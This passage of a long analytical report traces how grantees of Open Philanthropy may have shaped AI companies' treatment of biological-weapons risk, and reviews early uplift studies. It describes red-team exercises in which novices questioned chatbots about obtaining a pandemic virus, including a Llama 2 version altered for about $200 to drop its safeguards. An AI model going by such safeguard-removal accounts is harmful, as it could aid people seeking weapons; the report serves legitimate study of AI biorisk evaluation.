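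Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. Levine described this as support for safety work rather than an investment. The year before, OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Cruz's letter identifies Tasha McCauley, who left OpenAI's board in November 2023, as an adjunct scientist at RAND.

The appointments are mostly well documented, and neither RAND nor Open Philanthropy disputed them when Politico asked. They show that the funder's staff and grantees had access to two of the companies while those companies were writing their first frameworks. No public minutes or correspondence show what anyone in those roles said about biological weapons.

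### Appointments in government

Two of Matheny's colleagues moved between government and organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Benjamin Buchanan, who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, joined the White House while Matheny was there. Documents the Washington Examiner obtained under freedom of information law show that Matheny hired him under a statute that lets universities lend staff to the government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan said he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. His case is good evidence of a route into government, but it reveals little about biosecurity because his best-known work at the White House was on restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

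Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who previously worked with Matheny in the White House, has a clearer connection to biological risk. In September 2023 he testified to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks from AI, especially those involving biology. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

Open Philanthropy also helped pay for junior staff in Congress. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In autumn 2023, three senators leading the chamber's work on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Young's office said his fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had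 little to do with AI policy and worked mainly on the senator's role in a national commission on biotechnology. Matheny sat on Horizon's board, according to Cruz's letter.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have a policy interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals of its own and did not choose which office a fellow joined. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in selecting or placing fellows, even when it funded the programme directly.

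In August 2022 Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular view. Such a programme can increase the number of people in Congress who take biological catastrophe seriously without anyone giving them instructions.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

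On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set out how the federal government would handle AI. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. It also directed agencies to address the risk that AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

RAND had been promoting regulation of this kind since the spring. In April 2023 Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished. The plan did not become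 law, but it is the best-sourced example of drafting by a funded group, because RAND confirmed the email.

RAND's part in the executive order is less clear. In December 2023 Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for Section 4. Politico relied on an AI researcher's account and a recording, according to a summary in Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*. The summary lists the reporting requirements among the parts RAND helped draft.

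Matheny acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order, and a spokesperson later described its contribution as initial recommendations for some of the provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes Hiday as saying that RAND's job is to research important topics and then share that research. The two sides agree that RAND supplied proposals before the signing, but disagree about how much of the text was RAND's and whether this was ordinary technical advice. The researcher who spoke to Politico thought it was not, because RAND had proposed key provisions itself instead of just helping officials carry out their own plans. In a passage that Liberty Nation quotes, the researcher called this an "influence operation".

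Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the matter nine months later. He wrote to Matheny that RAND had apparently played an outsized part in drafting the order, and asked for an explanation and a list of the staff involved by 27 September 2024. As evidence, Cruz wrote that all six policy recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony were in the order.

Even if all six match, they do not establish who wrote the provisions. Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, less than six weeks before the signing, when officials may already have settled much of the text. He could have been arguing for measures he had proposed to the White House, or for ones he knew it had chosen.

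The letter is a useful guide to the dispute but a poor source for the facts. Cruz opposed the order, and his main complaint was that the administration wanted to control speech, not that it worried too much about biological weapons. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also put its 2023 gifts to RAND at $16 million, which includes the two AI gifts but omits the one for biosecurity.

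RAND had answered the broader charge about funding before Cruz wrote. Hiday told Politico in autumn 2023 that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that RAND's rules prevented any funder from influencing its analysis. Neither RAND nor its critics have published the drafts, which would show how much of the wording survived.

The order came too late to explain why Anthropic had put catastrophic misuse in its framework the month before. It could have affected OpenAI's framework, which followed in December.

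### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and British policy

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has worked on the British government much as RAND has worked on the American one, but its influence is harder to trace. The centre says it advises officials, criticises draft policies, runs workshops and helps to place outside experts in government.

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. A month earlier, Politico reported that researchers with ties to effective altruism "largely dominate" the country's efforts to regulate advanced AI. This is a reporter's judgement about a whole movement and doesn't show what the centre contributed to the summit or to any policy. Most of the evidence for the centre's influence comes from the centre itself. Think tanks have good reason to tell donors that their advice mattered, and officials rarely say publicly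 whose advice they took.

Open Philanthropy's £4 million grant to the centre came nine months after the summit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the centre well before then. Even if the centre did shape British policy in 2023, Open Philanthropy's grant could not have been the reason.

### SecureBio's tests and government contracts

SecureBio has the most direct connection to what companies do with their models. Its staff wrote in *AI and Biotechnology Risks* that their measurements could feed directly into developers' responsible scaling policies. Five developers cite SecureBio's tests in their own publications, so outsiders can confirm that some of this happened without relying on SecureBio.

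Besides supplying tests, SecureBio's AI team assessed models before release in 2025 and measured how human experts perform on the same tasks, according to Mueller and Donoughe. It also gave companies lists of dangerous biological topics and sets of training data so that they could filter what their models learned. Mueller and Donoughe write that this material went directly into the design of several leading models, which they do not name. If so, a group that Open Philanthropy funds has affected how companies train models as well as how they test them. This claim is harder to check than the one about tests, because companies seldom describe in detail how they filter their training data.

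Governments now buy the same expertise. SecureBio has a research contract with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. In February 2026, SecureBio announced a second major contract, with the European Commission's AI Office, as part of a consortium led by the nonprofit FAR.AI. SecureBio (2026) says it will spend three years adapting existing tests such as the virology test, writing new ones, and comparing models' scores with experts'. The work supports the EU's AI Act, so SecureBio will be helping both AI companies and one of their regulators measure biological risk.

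Mueller and Donoughe, describing their own organisation's success, report that SecureBio's virology test came up repeatedly at a House committee hearing on AI and biology, and that SecureBio staff briefed national security officials and a committee that advises on export controls. The hearing, at least, is on the public record.

The contracts show that SecureBio now has an established role in how others measure biological risk. But they all came after the companies had made biological weapons a priority, so they cannot show that SecureBio put the risk on the agenda in 2023.

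### Money from AI companies and their staff

AI companies also pay for some of this research. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Amazon and Meta later joined. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists board members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum supported the development of SecureBio's virology test through its work with a grant programme called the AI Safety Fund. It also supported a set of about 1,000 questions on bacterial threats by Nemesys Insights, another member of the European consortium. The Forum announced both in *Latest from the FMF* in June 2025. Mueller and Donoughe report several more grants from the Forum that year, including money for research on AI agents and on operational security.

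These grants make it hard to describe the virology test simply as Open Philanthropy's project. The funder had supported SecureBio for years, but its only published grant specifically for the test was the $37,000 for the comparison with experts. The companies whose models are tested also helped pay to build it. Their funding somewhat eases the concern that SecureBio designed the test to please a funder worried about pandemics, but it raises the opposite concern that SecureBio might avoid embarrassing the companies.

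Companies also sometimes pay SecureBio to assess their models. OpenAI, for example, paid for an assessment of GPT-5.5 in 2026. SecureBio also assesses Anthropic's models and receives donations from Anthropic employees.

The largest sum is the OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million grant for outbreak detection, which exceeds all of SecureBio's Open Philanthropy grants in the table combined. The foundation is legally separate from the company that makes ChatGPT but owns about a quarter of it, and the two have nearly identical boards.

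In its announcement, SecureBio said that only the detection team could spend the money, and that its policy was to judge models solely on their merits. The AI team set out more detailed rules in *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. Under these rules, the team may ask a company to cover the cost of an assessment but never accepts payment that depends on the result, and it discloses whether it received money. Companies see reports before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they have no right to remove unfavourable findings.

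SecureBio's conduct is some evidence that these rules work. In April 2026, while the foundation was still considering its grant, the AI team published an assessment of GPT-5.5 that reported serious weaknesses in the model's safeguards. However, one critical report cannot rule out a gradual drift towards leniency. The rules also do not remove a more basic pressure, which is that companies decide who may test an unreleased model, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. A tester that annoys them could lose access even if it never took their money.

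### Who funds Sentinel Bio

Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit grantmaker that works on preventing pandemics, and the Frontier Model Forum paid for a large laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices. If Sentinel Bio's money came from Open Philanthropy, the trial would be less independent of Open Philanthropy than it looks.

Sentinel Bio describes itself as an independent organisation with staff and advisers in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore. It makes grants and advises other donors. According to Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*, an unnamed donor gave $1,076,000 to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on Sentinel Bio's advice. Open Philanthropy has also funded the centre, but this overlap does not show that the two grantmakers share money.

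None of this identifies Sentinel Bio's own donors, and Open Philanthropy may or may not be among them.

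## How far the funded groups account for the priority

If the funded groups made biology the leading category, their work should predate the frameworks, and some passages or tests in the frameworks should be traceable to them. Companies and governments with few links to Open Philanthropy should have prioritized biology later or copied the choice. Other explanations should also not fully account for the priority.

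### The order of events

OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing models for biological risk before any framework existed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month to look for dangers in it, including specialists in biological, chemical and nuclear risks. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told senators that Anthropic had "originally approached" Gryphon, an American biosecurity research firm, and that Gryphon's work with AI developers began in February 2023.

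| Date | Companies and governments | Funded groups |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI starts recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 | |
| February 2023 | | Gryphon begins testing AI models |
| March 2023 | OpenAI publishes the results of its weapons tests | |
| April and May 2023 | | RAND receives large gifts for AI and biosecurity |
| June 2023 | | Researchers linked to SecureBio publish an exercise with students and chatbots |
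| July 2023 | Companies make commitments at the White House that mention biosecurity; Anthropic summarises its biology tests | |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework | Jeff Alstott of RAND testifies to a Senate subcommittee on the same day |
| October to December 2023 | President Biden signs his executive order; OpenAI publishes its framework | |
| January 2024 | | RAND publishes the final results of its attack-planning trial |
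| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework | |

This order of events rules out some simple claims about RAND. The final results from RAND (2024) came four months after Anthropic's framework, so they cannot have caused it. RAND's large gifts from Open Philanthropy came after Gryphon had begun testing models. RAND's results also had little visible effect on later frameworks. They showed no significant advantage for teams that used a chatbot, but Google DeepMind still included biology in its framework four months later.

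The funded groups may have had earlier or less visible influence. Open Philanthropy had been funding biosecurity since 2015 and SecureBio since about November 2022. RAND's trial, which Gryphon helped to run, used models from the summer of 2023, so its researchers may have been sharing impressions while Anthropic was writing its framework. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published that July, also mentions "papers with evidence of risks" without naming them in the text. OpenAI's framework came later, when more work by funded groups was available, but by then OpenAI had been studying the subject for over a year.

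### Traces in the first framework

Anthropic named some of the outside groups that helped with its framework, including ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR. It credited ARC Evals with originating the broader idea of a responsible scaling policy and with advice on testing whether a model could act autonomously. Anthropic based its plans for protecting model weights on a forthcoming report by Sella Nevo of RAND, Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs, and others. VentureBeat reported that Open Philanthropy helped fund that report. A funded group therefore clearly influenced the security rules in the first framework, but not its treatment of biology.

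Anthropic named nobody in its discussion of biology. It called biological weapons its "first area of effort", referred to its own earlier testing, and promised to consult biosecurity experts through a written report and workshops. Experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months probing a model in that testing. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identifies Gryphon as the firm that Anthropic hired. Gryphon probably ran the workshops too, since Casagrande described a series it had held for Anthropic with more than 20 experts.

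Gryphon only marginally counts as a funded group. Open Philanthropy's *Gryphon Scientific — Empirical Biosafety Research* records a grant of $2 million over three years, made in May 2020, to study laboratory safety measures, not AI. More importantly, Anthropic approached Gryphon, so the company already wanted to test for biological risk. Gryphon's findings may then have strengthened the company's concern. Casagrande was "surprised and dismayed" by how capable the models were, and Anthropic concluded that serious risks might be two to three years away. A funded group may therefore have confirmed the priority without originating it.

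The harms that Open Philanthropy and Anthropic described also differed in scale. Open Philanthropy's staff had argued for biosecurity mainly because of catastrophes that might kill hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic gave thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as examples of the catastrophes its first framework covered, while noting that the worst cases could be much larger. Gryphon's workshops covered harms well short of a pandemic, including damage to ecosystems and to the biotechnology economy. These differences are weak evidence that Anthropic did not simply copy the funder's reasoning in its first framework, since a company could accept the funder's argument and still set a lower bar.

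### Other companies and governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models for major risks "such as biosecurity and cybersecurity". Several of these companies had much weaker ties to effective altruism than Anthropic did, and the first company safety framework came two months later. But all seven signed the same text, which Anthropic had advocated for, so the commitments are good evidence that the companies were willing to treat biosecurity as a major risk, but not that each had decided to do so independently.

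Later agreement is even weaker evidence of the funded groups' influence. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft jointly warned Congress about AI and biological weapons, according to Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026), but by then they had almost three years of frameworks and test results to draw on.

Meta is a more useful comparison because it had a commercial reason to reject biological risk as a category. It was releasing its models' weights for anyone to download, and opponents of such releases often cited biological weapons. Meta's framework included the category anyway. This counts against the idea that only companies close to effective altruism took the danger seriously, and against the cynical explanation that leading companies promoted the fear to hold back competitors who give their models away.

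Governments also took up biological risk from AI. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) lists Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul among the places where it came up. In May 2024, 26 nations agreed to cooperate on risk thresholds for AI systems that could create biological weapons, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*.

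The American government, at least, was in regular contact with people Open Philanthropy supported. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows, including some at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal. Nevo told VentureBeat that his RAND centre was not directly involved in the executive order, but that its work may have indirectly influenced sections other than those on security.

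Such contact did not always lead to the conclusion critics would predict. Senator Todd Young's Horizon fellow worked mainly on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Young chaired and which advised Congress. In January 2024, the commission concluded that language models did not yet significantly increase the risk of someone creating a biological weapon.

### Explanations that do not depend on the funder

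Governments had treated biological weapons as a special danger for about a century before chatbots. Peppin and colleagues trace the tradition from the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 to the responses to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the American anthrax letters of 2001. OpenAI drew directly on this tradition when it tested whether GPT-4 could help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and it took its definition of proliferation from NATO. In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, Gaulkin (2023) suggested that no Silicon Valley company had cited that definition in a product announcement before.

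Some of OpenAI's testers came from arms control and foreign policy, including Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations and specialists in chemical weapons or in verifying nuclear warheads. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 could save a would-be weapon maker some research time but was not enough by itself, and Kahn told Gaulkin that she "didn't think it was that scary". OpenAI nevertheless included these weapons in its framework nine months later. Among explanations for the priority other than the funded groups, OpenAI's path to including them is the best documented.

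Even this path had some connection to the funded groups. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, then one of the funder's leaders, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. OpenAI also acknowledged that its way of finding testers probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms", and people Open Philanthropy supported had helped shape those communities' concerns.

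The weapons tradition also does not explain why biology came first. In March 2023 OpenAI treated the four kinds of weapon together, as one of a dozen topics, but six months later Anthropic was starting with biology. Anthropic said it had focused on the dangers that it thought would arise first and for which it could design reasonable tests, and that it had used biology as a trial for methods it hoped to apply elsewhere. It also thought national security was a good area for cooperation because governments were "naturally familiar" with it. These reasons are plausible, but the judgement that biological misuse would come early also matched the views of biosecurity specialists, some of whom Open Philanthropy supported.

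The beliefs of Anthropic's founders may explain the rest of the priority, though it is hard to tell when those beliefs formed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, warned the Senate in July 2023 that AI could soon help people to cause large-scale destruction, especially through biology. By then he had seen his company's test results, so the testimony doesn't show what he thought before the work began. His beliefs are also hard to separate from the funder's influence, because he had once shared a home with Karnofsky and ideas could have passed between them in either direction without any grant.

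The Covid pandemic showed everyone how much harm an outbreak can do, which probably made companies and officials more receptive. It cannot explain why Anthropic moved before the other companies, since all of them had lived through it, or Open Philanthropy's interest, which began about five years before the pandemic.

Biological weapons are also an easy risk to agree on, since almost nobody objects to a promise not to help people make them. By contrast, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disagreed over whether persuasion belongs in a framework, and any rule about it raises questions about politics and free speech. American lawmakers reacted to a similar fear about dangerous instructions long before chatbots. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein tried to ban bomb-making instructions from the internet, and Congress later outlawed sharing them in narrow circumstances,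 as Semafor recounts. This broad agreement helps explain why the category spread and why companies kept it when they dropped others, but it does not explain who proposed it.

Companies' own products now give them a further reason to prioritize biological risk. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) described how biologists were using Claude and warned that people could misuse the same abilities. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind researcher made much the same point about vaccines and weapons that year. This reason was weaker in 2023, when models were less capable.

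### The critics' case and the defence

The critics' case is strongest when they consider the whole network rather than any single grant. Open Philanthropy decided in 2015 that biological catastrophe deserved more attention. It then paid researchers to study the danger, supported fellows who advised politicians about it, and funded an organisation that wrote tests for it. One of its senior staff was on Anthropic's board when the company published its framework. On this view, the funder shaped both how the problem was understood and how it was measured, so alarming test scores seemed to confirm a concern that the same network had promoted.

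The anonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) made the most detailed version of this argument in *Propaganda or Science*, which followed every citation about biological risk in a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper on releasing powerful models openly. Much of the cited evidence came from a single exercise with students that had no comparison group using only the internet. Two of the exercise's authors worked at SecureBio, and Open Philanthropy had also funded the policy centre and several of the other organisations in the citation chain. 1a3orn argued that this kind of research was not a real test because it could not have led to the conclusion that open models were safe.

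This criticism of the research is serious, and an author on a second SecureBio paper that it targeted accepted part of it. The author replied that comparing the results with Google searches would have made the study more rigorous, and agreed that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The author maintained that future models could.

However, 1a3orn was examining a policy paper about open models, not the reasons for companies' frameworks. The blogger thought the best evidence in the set came from Anthropic, although nobody outside the company could check it. The citation trail therefore does not explain the companies' own tests.

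Open Philanthropy may have funded these groups because they already agreed with it. An employee of a research organisation it funded, replying to 1a3orn, reported only one case in a year and a half in which the funder had proposed a project, a set of case studies on standards. Expertise was also scarce. Nevo told VentureBeat that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience had probably dealt with them.

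The groups also did not all agree. Another commenter, Smith, pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded research arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk. Staff at two other organisations it has funded also expressed doubts. In 2023 Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks told Gaulkin that GPT-4 did not seem to provide the scientific steps needed to turn raw materials into a weapon, and Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Semafor that nobody could predict how a new pathogen would behave in a human population. RAND's trial is the clearest case, because it had a comparison group and its published result did not support the alarm.

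This is good evidence that the funder did not dictate conclusions, but weaker evidence that its money made no difference. A donor can change a debate by deciding which honest researchers can afford to work full time. If one donor funds much of a small field, other experts are scarce partly because other donors chose not to fund them. Some critics now worry about influence in the other direction. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the effective altruism movement had grown too close to AI companies.

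### Choosing the category and measuring it

The funded groups seem to have been one influence among several on the decision to include biological weapons in the frameworks. The frameworks would probably have covered these weapons without the groups' work, because OpenAI was already testing for four kinds of weapon with help from arms control specialists, and governments needed little persuading. There is a stronger case that the groups influenced Anthropic's decision to put biology first on its list. Even there, the influence most likely came through convictions shared among people who knew each other, which grant records cannot measure.

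The groups' influence on measurement is much easier to document. Peppin and colleagues compared four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan attacks and found that Gryphon had taken part in three: RAND's, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic. OpenAI also designed biology questions and detailed marking guides with Gryphon for a later model, according to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). SecureBio's tests have since become common across the industry. Test designers decide which parts of the task to examine, whose performance to compare and what counts as a good answer.

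The companies also influenced this. In its first framework, Anthropic had already proposed experiments comparing people of similar expertise working with and without a model. Casagrande called for larger experiments of that kind in December 2023 and called the lack of them a major shortcoming of his firm's work. Companies later helped pay for SecureBio's virology test.

How a company measures risk can affect what it does long after it has chosen which categories of risk to cover. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because its tests could not rule out danger, and different tests might have led it to act earlier, later or not at all.

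## Threat arguments and demonstrations without a comparison group

When Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, the public case for treating AI as a biological danger rested mainly on a classroom exercise, Anthropic's summary of its own unpublished research, and an argument about who could carry out an attack.

### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

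1. An engineered pathogen could kill millions of people, or many more.
2. Few people now have the skill to make and release one.
3. AI models can pass on much of that skill.
4. Some of the people who gain the skill would use it.

If all four claims are true, and nothing else stops the new attackers, better models lead to more attacks. All four are empirical, but some are much easier to test than others.

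Natural pandemics show that a virus can kill millions of people. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) put deaths from Covid at 20 million or more. It is less certain that an attacker could cause as many. They thought no publicly known virus within an amateur's reach was especially likely to start a pandemic. They warned mostly about viruses that scientists had yet to discover or create, so their warning depended on progress in biology as well as in AI.

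Estimates of how many people have the skill are rough. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) cited a figure of up to 30,000 researchers who could assemble one common type of virus. The figure comes from an earlier paper by Kevin Esvelt, SecureBio's co-founder and a co-author of the 2023 paper. It covers a single laboratory task, which is only part of what an attack would require.

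The number of people able to cause a pandemic matters even if almost none of them want to. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million of them tries each year. A group of 30,000 would then produce an attempt about every 33 years, and a group of 300,000 about every three years. This assumes that newly capable people are as likely to try as trained scientists. They might be more likely to, since years of supervised training probably deter or expose some dangerous people, but they might also give up sooner.

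Researchers can test the claim that models spread skill more directly than the other claims in the threat argument, by comparing people with and without access to a model. Experiments cannot show how many people would attempt mass murder, and nobody can safely test how many people an engineered virus would kill.

### Chatbots and design tools

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of model that could increase the danger. Chatbots mainly widen access, because they explain existing knowledge to people without training. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins or other biological agents, mainly increase the maximum possible harm, because they could eventually help experts create pathogens worse than any in nature.

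Several company frameworks have a similar split between their lower and higher thresholds. In 2023 the design tools could produce only proteins with single, fairly simple functions. Sandbrink thought an attack with an AI-designed pathogen was unlikely because it would require a rare motive and considerable skill, time and money.

Sandbrink was a researcher at Oxford, and Open Philanthropy funded his doctoral work. He ran no experiment, and he described the risks as "still largely speculative".

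The two kinds of tool have since begun to merge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by experts from many countries, AI agents can now operate design tools and laboratory equipment for users who type in ordinary language. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects that within a few years people will send biology questions to agents that choose the right specialised tools and explain the results. Amateurs might then gain some of the abilities that Sandbrink expected mainly experts to have.

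### Two exercises at MIT

Soice and colleagues ran the classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They divided students and instructors without a scientific background into three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour to ask chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. Together, the groups learned the names of four candidate viruses and received general advice on obtaining them. The chatbots rarely refused to answer. The researchers noticed that the chatbots had missed an essential requirement for making one of the viruses.

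The researchers called their method a "qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They kept no detailed records and relied on what each group reported at the end. The participants had already heard experts discuss biological risk, and they could use search engines on their own devices, so some of what they found may not have come from the chatbots.

Soice and colleagues wrote that once scientists had credibly identified a pandemic virus, chatbots would put it within reach of a great many people, including some who had never worked in a laboratory. This conclusion went much further than the method allowed, because the participants did no laboratory work and showed only that they could find out about a procedure.

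The acknowledgements name no funder, but two of the five authors worked at SecureBio. The paper recommended that outside specialists in catastrophic biological risk test new models before release. It also recommended that companies remove the most dangerous publications from their training data. The researchers thought these would be less than 1 percent of the papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. SecureBio later provided both. The advice may still have been good, but some of the people who reported the danger worked for an organisation that could sell the services they recommended.

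Gopal and colleagues ran a larger exercise that autumn with money from Open Philanthropy. Seven of the nine authors listed SecureBio as an affiliation. The team recruited 17 people around Boston, from beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, and gave them one to three hours to work out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. The researchers chose a virus that, based on conversations with specialists, they thought had about a 95 percent chance of failing to spread today.

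Participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released. One version had Meta's safeguards, and outside developers had altered the other so that it would answer anything. Participants could also search the web. The version with safeguards almost always refused, while the altered version nearly always answered, though its answers sometimes included made-up references that wasted participants' time.

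The researchers then checked the conversations against a private list of the information someone would need. No participant had obtained all of it, though one came close. When participants missed something, the researchers asked the altered model themselves and got the answer every time. These answers are much weaker evidence about novices, because the researchers already knew what to ask.

This exercise compared a model that refuses with one that doesn't. That comparison shows how much the safeguards hold back, but it can't measure uplift because it doesn't show how far the participants would have got with neither model.

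The researchers had better evidence for their point about safeguards. They put the cost of altering the model at about $200, compared with several million dollars to train it, so a company that releases a model's weights cannot count on its safeguards surviving. Whether this matters depends on how dangerous the model is without them. Gopal and colleagues conceded that openly releasing existing models arguably did not yet do more harm than good. They wrote that releasing future models would, but their experiment did not show when.

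### Anthropic's testimony to the Senate

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a Senate subcommittee in July about six months of research by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts into whether models could help with the harder steps in using biology to cause harm. He addressed the comparison with the internet, saying that certain steps require knowledge that people cannot find "on Google or in textbooks". He said models could fill in some of the harder steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". If the trend continued, he saw a substantial risk that models without safeguards would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years.

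Amodei had the right comparison in mind, but he published no data. In his testimony, he did not say how many experts took part, what tasks they set, how often the models were right or whether anyone tried the same tasks with a search engine. He offered senators a private briefing instead. Anthropic's incentives were mixed. A warning about what AI will soon be able to do can serve as advertising, but Amodei also asked for mandatory testing and accepted that it might slow the whole industry.

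By the end of his forecast period in July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. This fits the direction of the forecast but does not show that the models had filled in all the missing pieces. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described substantial uncertainty about how far AI raises the overall risk.

The testimony is also of some relevance to how far funded groups influenced Anthropic. Amodei mentioned that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had raised similar concerns in the Senate in March 2023. The head of a funded group had therefore made the argument publicly six months before the first framework, though Anthropic's study had apparently begun by about January. Esvelt disclosed in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) that he had previously worked with Anthropic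 on evaluations through MIT. He gave no dates, so it is unclear whether he was one of the experts in Amodei's study.

### What a search-only group would have shown

The blogger 1a3orn's essay *Propaganda or Science* set two conditions for good evidence that models add to the danger. A model must provide help that people could not easily get elsewhere, and the lack of that help must be a real obstacle to making a weapon. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, for example, is getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

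Neither MIT exercise tested whether people could have got the same help elsewhere, so neither could calculate uplift. If ten people learn something alarming from a chatbot in an hour, ten others with a search engine might learn half as much, or just as much. 1a3orn ran a handful of searches and thought that even a non-expert could easily find most of the alarming material in the classroom paper. This was one person's impression, but the paper offered no evidence against it. Gopal and colleagues acknowledged that the information on their checklist was available in public sources, which shows that experts could find it without a chatbot but not that beginners could.

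Sandbrink made the same objection to the classroom exercise in a version of his paper that he revised after President Biden's October 2023 executive order. Although Open Philanthropy supported his doctorate, he criticised research by people at another group it funded.

Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the criticism. They claimed that chatbots make difficult subjects much quicker to understand, not that they reveal secrets, and that "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." This is plausible, since people pay for tutors even though libraries are free. But a search-only group would have shown whether people without a chatbot took longer, gave up sooner or thought the task less feasible. 1a3orn also objected that if good search engines had been invented only in 2020, researchers could have used almost the same words to warn about Google.

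One of the study's authors later said that the team had discussed a search-only group beforehand, decided against it, and was now considering adding one. The author also challenged sceptics to bet that chatbots would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years, and argued that those who refused needed to explain why models would help with medicines but not with weapons. This argument is a good reason to expect some uplift eventually, but it does not show how much, or whether attackers would gain more than defenders.

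1a3orn replied that most of the useful questions look innocent, so closed models would answer them too. If so, restricting open models would achieve little. That weakens the paper's case against releasing weights, but the danger would be just as great and harder to control.

Another defence, from a SecureBio employee, was that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. Gopal and colleagues withheld their checklist and most of the conversations for this reason. The employee admitted that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong, and 1a3orn replied that people who want new laws based on secret evidence must be exceptionally open about everything else. The danger is a fair reason to withhold the conversations, but it does not explain the lack of a comparison group, because researchers can publish how two groups scored without publishing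 what either learned, as RAND did in 2024.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Whether missing information is the real obstacle is an older question. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, traces the idea of tacit knowledge in science to Michael Polanyi. He argued in the 1960s that scientific progress depends partly on know-how researchers pick up through practice and tradition.

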